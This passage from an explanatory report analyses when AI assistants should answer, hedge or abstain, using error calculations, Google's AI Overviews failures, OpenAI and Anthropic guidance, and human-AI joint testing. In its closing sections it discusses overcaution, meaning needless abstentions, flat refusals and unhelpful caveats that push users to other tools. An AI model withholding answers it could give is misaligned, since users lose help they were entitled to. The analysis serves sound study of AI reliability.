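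The calculation also assumes that people behave the same way at every threshold, and they may not. If errors become so rare at 0.75 that people stop checking, joint errors rise from 49.2 to 62, and the office would have done better with a threshold of 0.5 and people checking as they did before. Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 reduces joint errors only if people keep checking at least 36% of the answers.

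If an absurd error makes people stop using the assistant, they answer all 1,000 questions themselves and get 150 wrong. That is about three times the total with a threshold of 0.75 and more than twice the total with no threshold.

### Severe errors and who takes the question

Earlier, a stricter threshold for questions about medicine doses raised the system's score because abstentions carried no penalty. The joint calculation penalizes an abstention according to what the person then gets wrong.

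The assistant answers the same 60 dose questions with 98% accuracy, so it makes 1.2 errors on average, of which 0.72 go uncaught. If it instead passed all 60 to people who err 15% of the time, they would make 9 errors on average, while a pharmacist who errs on one question in 200 would make 0.3. Handing over these questions helps only if the person who gets them is wrong less than 1.2% of the time (0.72 out of 60).

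If an error does the same harm whoever makes it, severity affects the threshold only through the time an abstention takes up. That time matters less as errors get worse, so the threshold should rise with severity, but in this example never above 0.75. Reducing errors further requires changing something other than the threshold. For example, the office could require a check of every dose answer, which takes 60 checks instead of 30 and leaves 0.24 errors, slightly fewer than the pharmacist would make working alone.

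Support for severity thresholds so far comes mostly from calculations like these, and a working version may not behave as its designers intend. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks that was designed to intervene sooner when the stakes were higher. It subtracted an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust, and intervened when the difference passed a limit. Over 15 sessions, adjusting the limit for risk did not make the interventions sensitive to risk. The researchers attribute this to comparing two single numbers instead of the evidence behind them.

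### Catching absurd answers

A confidence threshold lets through absurd answers to which the model assigns high confidence, so a policy needs another way to find them. The best-known attempt came after Google launched AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, to all American users in May 2024. Within weeks, people were sharing ridiculous examples, along with many fakes.

In *AI Overviews*, its statement on the errors, Google traced one to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Hardly anyone had asked this before, and almost nobody had written about it seriously. A geological software company had republished a satirical piece about it, and the overview linked to that. The advice to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza came from a discussion forum. Google had designed the feature to show only information that top search results supported, so a check that the answer matched its source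 would have passed the answer about rocks.

Google reported more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions that shouldn't get an overview. It limited the use of satire and humour, and of posts by ordinary users that could lead to misleading advice. It also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of question where they had not been helpful, and tightened the conditions for showing them on health questions.

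These changes depend on the type of question and the quality of the source, not on the model's confidence. Several of them are abstentions, and Google loses little by abstaining because users still get the ordinary search results. In its statement, Google did not say how many absurd answers the changes prevented or how many useful overviews they removed. It did report content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries, but that figure counts harmful or obscene overviews and can miss ones that are only wrong.

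At the request of *The New York Times*, the start-up Oumi tested the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews by running the 4,326 SimpleQA questions through Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The newspaper reported that the overviews were right 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. They also became harder to check. The Decoder reported that the linked sources failed to confirm 37% of the correct answers in the first round and 56% in the second. These figures imply that the share of overviews that were both right and confirmed by a link fell from about 54% to 40%.

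A Google spokesperson disputed the results, telling the newsletter The Deep View (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026) that the study used one AI system to grade another, relied on a test known for errors in its answer key, and didn't reflect what people search for. The last point is the strongest, because a 9% error rate on SimpleQA is a poor estimate of the rate in everyday searches. The grading problems matter less for the comparison between the two rounds, if they affected both equally.

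*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reproduces a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus, who compared AI search to a car that goes out of control 10% of the time. Most wrong answers to trivia questions do much less damage than an out-of-control car. The accuracy figures also don't show whether the 2024 restrictions worked, because SimpleQA doesn't test for absurd advice and the improvement came with a new model.

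An ordinary assistant has no search results to show in place of a blocked answer, so false alarms do more harm. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is absurd, and a separate checker blocks 90% of absurd answers and 1% of sensible ones. Over 800 answers, it will block about 8 sensible ones, and there is only an 8% chance that even one answer is absurd. When people answer those 8 questions themselves, the office makes about one more joint error. But the checker also reduces the risk that somebody abandons the assistant, which would add about 100 errors over 1,000 questions. On these invented figures, the checker prevents more errors than it causes, on average, if at least one in seven people who see an absurd answer would give up the assistant.

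The checker could also send a suspicious answer back to the model before blocking it. Models could often supply the neglected fact in the car wash question when asked about it separately, so asking the model what has to be at the car wash for the plan to work might catch the error. This second prompt would require extra computing and add a short delay. Asking the model whether it is sure would probably be less effective.

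### Replies between an answer and "I don't know"

The joint calculation allows only an answer or an abstention, but an assistant has other options, such as hedging. The fullest public guidance on them is OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025).

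The ranking gives the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them, so it doesn't set a threshold. Suppose a confident correct answer is worth 1 point, a hedged correct answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged error −2 and a confident error −3. A hedged answer then beats no answer when the model is more than 71% likely to be right, and a confident answer beats a hedged one above 83%. Without the option to hedge, the threshold would be 75%, so hedging replaces some abstentions and some confident answers. If a hedged error were worth −2.9 points, because people tend to overlook hedges, a hedged answer would beat no answer only above about 78% and beat a confident answer only below about 33%. No probability meets both conditions, so the assistant should then go back to the single threshold of 75%.

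OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. OpenAI asks for more caution when an error could cause serious financial or physical harm. It also wants the model to express doubt in words such as "I think", not percentages, unless someone asks for numbers.

The examples in the document show what the intermediate replies look like:

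- **A less specific answer.** Asked how many species of large animal died out in the last ice age, the model should give a range such as 100 to 150. OpenAI counts "127" as a violation. The user loses precision, which hardly matters here but would make the reply useless for a tax deadline.
- **A clarifying question.** If the photograph of a pill bottle is too blurred to read, the model should ask for the name of the medicine. OpenAI rejects both a flat "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill is ibuprofen. Questions cost the user time, though, so a model asked about colleges in Rochester should assume the city in New York, say so, and let the user correct it.
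- **A handover.** Asked for the MD5 hash of "gremlin", a string of characters that a program calculates from a word, the model should recommend a tool that can compute it. This works only if the tool or person can do better than the model.

Hedging has a smaller downside than any of these. Kim's experiment supports it most directly, but an assistant that is usually right has to reserve hedges mainly for doubtful answers.

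The examples also show why an abstention should come with a reason. A user who reads "I can't read the label" knows to take a better photograph, but one who reads "I don't know" has to guess whether the model lacks the fact, has misread the question or is following a safety rule. A wrong reason can waste the user's time. Liang and colleagues trained a model to explain its abstentions, and on their own test its explanation did not match the reference in about a fifth of the cases where it rightly abstained. In one of their illustrations, a model correctly abstains on the problem with the undefined *y* but asks for information that would not help to solve it.

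### What developers have committed to

OpenAI gives its guidance on uncertainty the lowest of the Model Spec's five levels of authority, so a user or a business that builds on the model can override it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the Model Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The update summary doesn't mention any change to the ranking of outcomes.

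The models don't always reach the goal the document describes. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the text. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, the top scorer, was also the grader, although the researchers checked its scoring instructions against human judgements. The test averaged fewer than three conversations per point, so it gives only a rough measure of how well a model handles uncertainty. It also used simple everyday situations without trick questions.

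Anthropic's comparable document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), asks Claude to be "calibrated", acknowledging when it is unsure or doesn't know and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. It describes giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people as "epistemic cowardice". It also tells Claude never to regard an unhelpful response as automatically safe. That passage is about requests that might lead to harm, but the reasoning also applies to abstaining for lack of knowledge, since the user still has to get the answer from somewhere.

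The constitution also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the best single way to respond to all of them. Anthropic has malicious and innocent users in mind, but the exercise also shows a risk in answering factual questions that an average error rate hides. If a model is 97% sure of a dose and gives all 1,000 users the same answer, that answer is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them, rather than wrong for 30.

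Both companies have committed to honesty about uncertainty, but neither document gives a number for how sure a model must be before it answers. A business that needs a threshold has to set its own, and the experiments with small open models suggest applying it outside the model instead of in the prompt.

### Keeping the policy accurate

An abstention threshold that suits an office in January may be wrong by June, because the model changes and staff ask it new kinds of questions. The errors that get through leave little evidence, so the problem can be hard to notice.

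People tend to check answers that look doubtful, so they rarely check confident ones. A **random audit** corrects for this by having someone who can establish the truth check a random sample of released answers. If 2% of answers are wrong, an audit of 60 has a 30% chance of finding no errors. Being 95% sure of finding at least one takes an audit of about 150, or two and a half hours at a minute per answer.

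Random audits are impractical for finding very rare errors. To be 95% sure of finding an absurd answer that occurs once in 10,000 replies, an office would have to audit about 30,000 replies, which would take 500 hours. User reports are a better source, because users recognise absurd answers without help. A developer can then search for similar cases, as Lakkaraju's team did with white dogs. But users don't report plausible errors they haven't noticed, so a developer who relied on reports alone would conclude that most errors are absurd.

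An audit should also sample the withheld answers, because auditors can't tell from the released ones how many correct answers a strict threshold is blocking.

Users should also learn how the assistant's answers turned out. In Jones's third experiment, such **outcome feedback** made students warier of an assistant with a bad record, but also more likely to accept an error from one with a good record. Listing only past successes could therefore do harm. Including the failures and breaking the record down by type of question would be safer. The bookkeeper would then see that the assistant has been right on 98 of 100 formulas and 14 of 20 deadlines. Outcomes can be slow and expensive to collect, particularly when the bookkeeper first learns of an error from the tax office months later.

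*CRiDiT* offers limited evidence on how to respond when someone trusts a system too much. The design called for explanations, but Ding and colleagues found that corrections narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in all six cases they observed. Six cases are very few, and the gap can narrow either because the person becomes warier or because the corrected system scores as more trustworthy. Only greater wariness would protect the person from the next error.

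**Recalibration** uses the audited answers to reset the confidence scores or the threshold. It is necessary because corrections made on one set of factual questions can work badly on another, as they did with Moon's filter. An office should recalibrate after every change of model and whenever the mix of questions shifts, for instance when tax season begins. Fresh questions with known answers are expensive to obtain, and an office with only a small sample of them must accept more abstentions, a looser guarantee, or both.

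### Testing people and system together

A developer can't learn whether an abstention policy reduces joint errors by testing only the model, because that depends on what people do with its answers and abstentions. Joint Activity Testing, which its developers describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), measures people and the AI together. They give people a range of realistic cases, including ones where the AI does well, moderately well and very badly, and analyse these separately instead of averaging them.

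In their largest published example, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Sometimes they worked alone, and sometimes they saw an early-warning program's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its notes on the patient's vital signs, or both. The score measured how well their ratings separated emergencies from other cases.

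The nurses did 53% to 67% better with the program's best predictions than they had alone, but 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones. Performance can fall by more than 100% because nurses can end up rating emergencies lower than other cases. For example, if the nurses alone rated emergencies 3 points higher than other cases, a fall of 100% would mean they rated both the same, and a fall of 120% would mean they rated emergencies 0.6 points lower.

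The program did badly on some cases that nurses found easy when they worked alone, and the nurses followed its wrong predictions instead of overruling them. Adding notes to the prediction made no significant difference. The results describe the program's best and worst predictions but not how often each occurred, so they don't show that it did harm overall. They do suggest that people can't be counted on to catch a system's failures on questions they find easy, at least when the wrong answer is a plausible number on a screen rather than obviously absurd advice.

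The nurses' program always gave a prediction, so the closest medical example of a system that hands over uncertain cases is the model in Jabbour's experiment. When that model deferred, clinicians regained some accuracy but also left more conditions untreated, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown. A hospital could require clinicians to record a decision on every condition the model passes to them, so that a blank isn't mistaken for a negative result. This would take extra time for each patient, and the hospital would have to test whether it reduces the omissions.

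A test of an assistant should separately report coverage, severe errors, how often people check answers, and how many errors they find when they do. In the 1,000-question example, people check half of the answers and find 80% of the errors in them. If they checked 80% and found only half of the errors, the number of joint errors would be the same. But an office with the first pattern needs to check more answers, while one with the second needs to check them more carefully.

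Detection rates are the hardest of these to measure, because in ordinary work nobody knows where the errors are. A tester can plant both absurd and plausible errors and count how many of them people catch. In a real office, someone must remove the planted errors before they reach a client. Questionnaires are no substitute for this test, because people can misjudge their own performance. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

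AI Frontiers concedes that joint tests are slower and more expensive than automatic tests of a model. They also need expertise to design. The developers of the method have an interest in promoting it, though the problem they describe also appears in other people's experiments. An afternoon's test will also miss the gradual loss of attention that makes a nearly perfect assistant dangerous, so an office that introduces a stricter threshold should measure again after a few months how often staff check the assistant's answers.

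### The bolder competitor

The most serious practical objection to abstention is that people dislike it. An assistant that often declines to answer is less useful, and its users can switch to one that always answers. They may not notice that the new one is less reliable, because many of its errors are plausible. One company's caution would then do little for the users who leave.

There is some evidence that companies feel this pressure. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to give more accurate answers with fewer unnecessary "dead ends" and "caveats", citing user feedback. Its note on the update gives no figures on whether the removed caveats had accompanied right or wrong answers. Kim's participants also said they were less inclined to use the system when it hedged in the first person.

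The joint calculation gives an idea of how many users can leave before a stricter threshold leads to more errors than a looser one. Suppose some users leave an assistant with a threshold of 0.75 for one that answers everything, and still check half of its answers. Their joint errors rise from 49.2 to 69.6 per 1,000 questions. If more than 18% of users leave, total joint errors across all users are higher than if the company had set the threshold at 0.5 and kept everyone. If those who leave also stop checking answers, this break-even share falls to about 5%.

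The best reply is that the objection applies mainly to needless and unhelpful abstentions, and a company can reduce both without releasing more errors. With a score that better separates right answers from wrong ones, the assistant can withhold fewer right answers. A clarifying question or a range helps the user more than a flat refusal. The company could also add a button that reveals the withheld answer, marked as a guess. Bondi's experiment suggests that users should try the question themselves before pressing it.

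Much also depends on who chooses the assistant. Somebody looking for a quick answer at home may prefer the one that guesses and seldom be harmed by its errors. The bookkeeper's employer suffers when she gets a deadline wrong, so it has reason to prefer an assistant that asks which tax year she means. But the employer can act on that preference only if it can compare the two assistants' errors, and guessing raises the accuracy scores that companies usually advertise. A company could find out how many people really leave by giving two groups of users different thresholds for several months and recording what they ask, what they check and how often they take the same question to another assistant.
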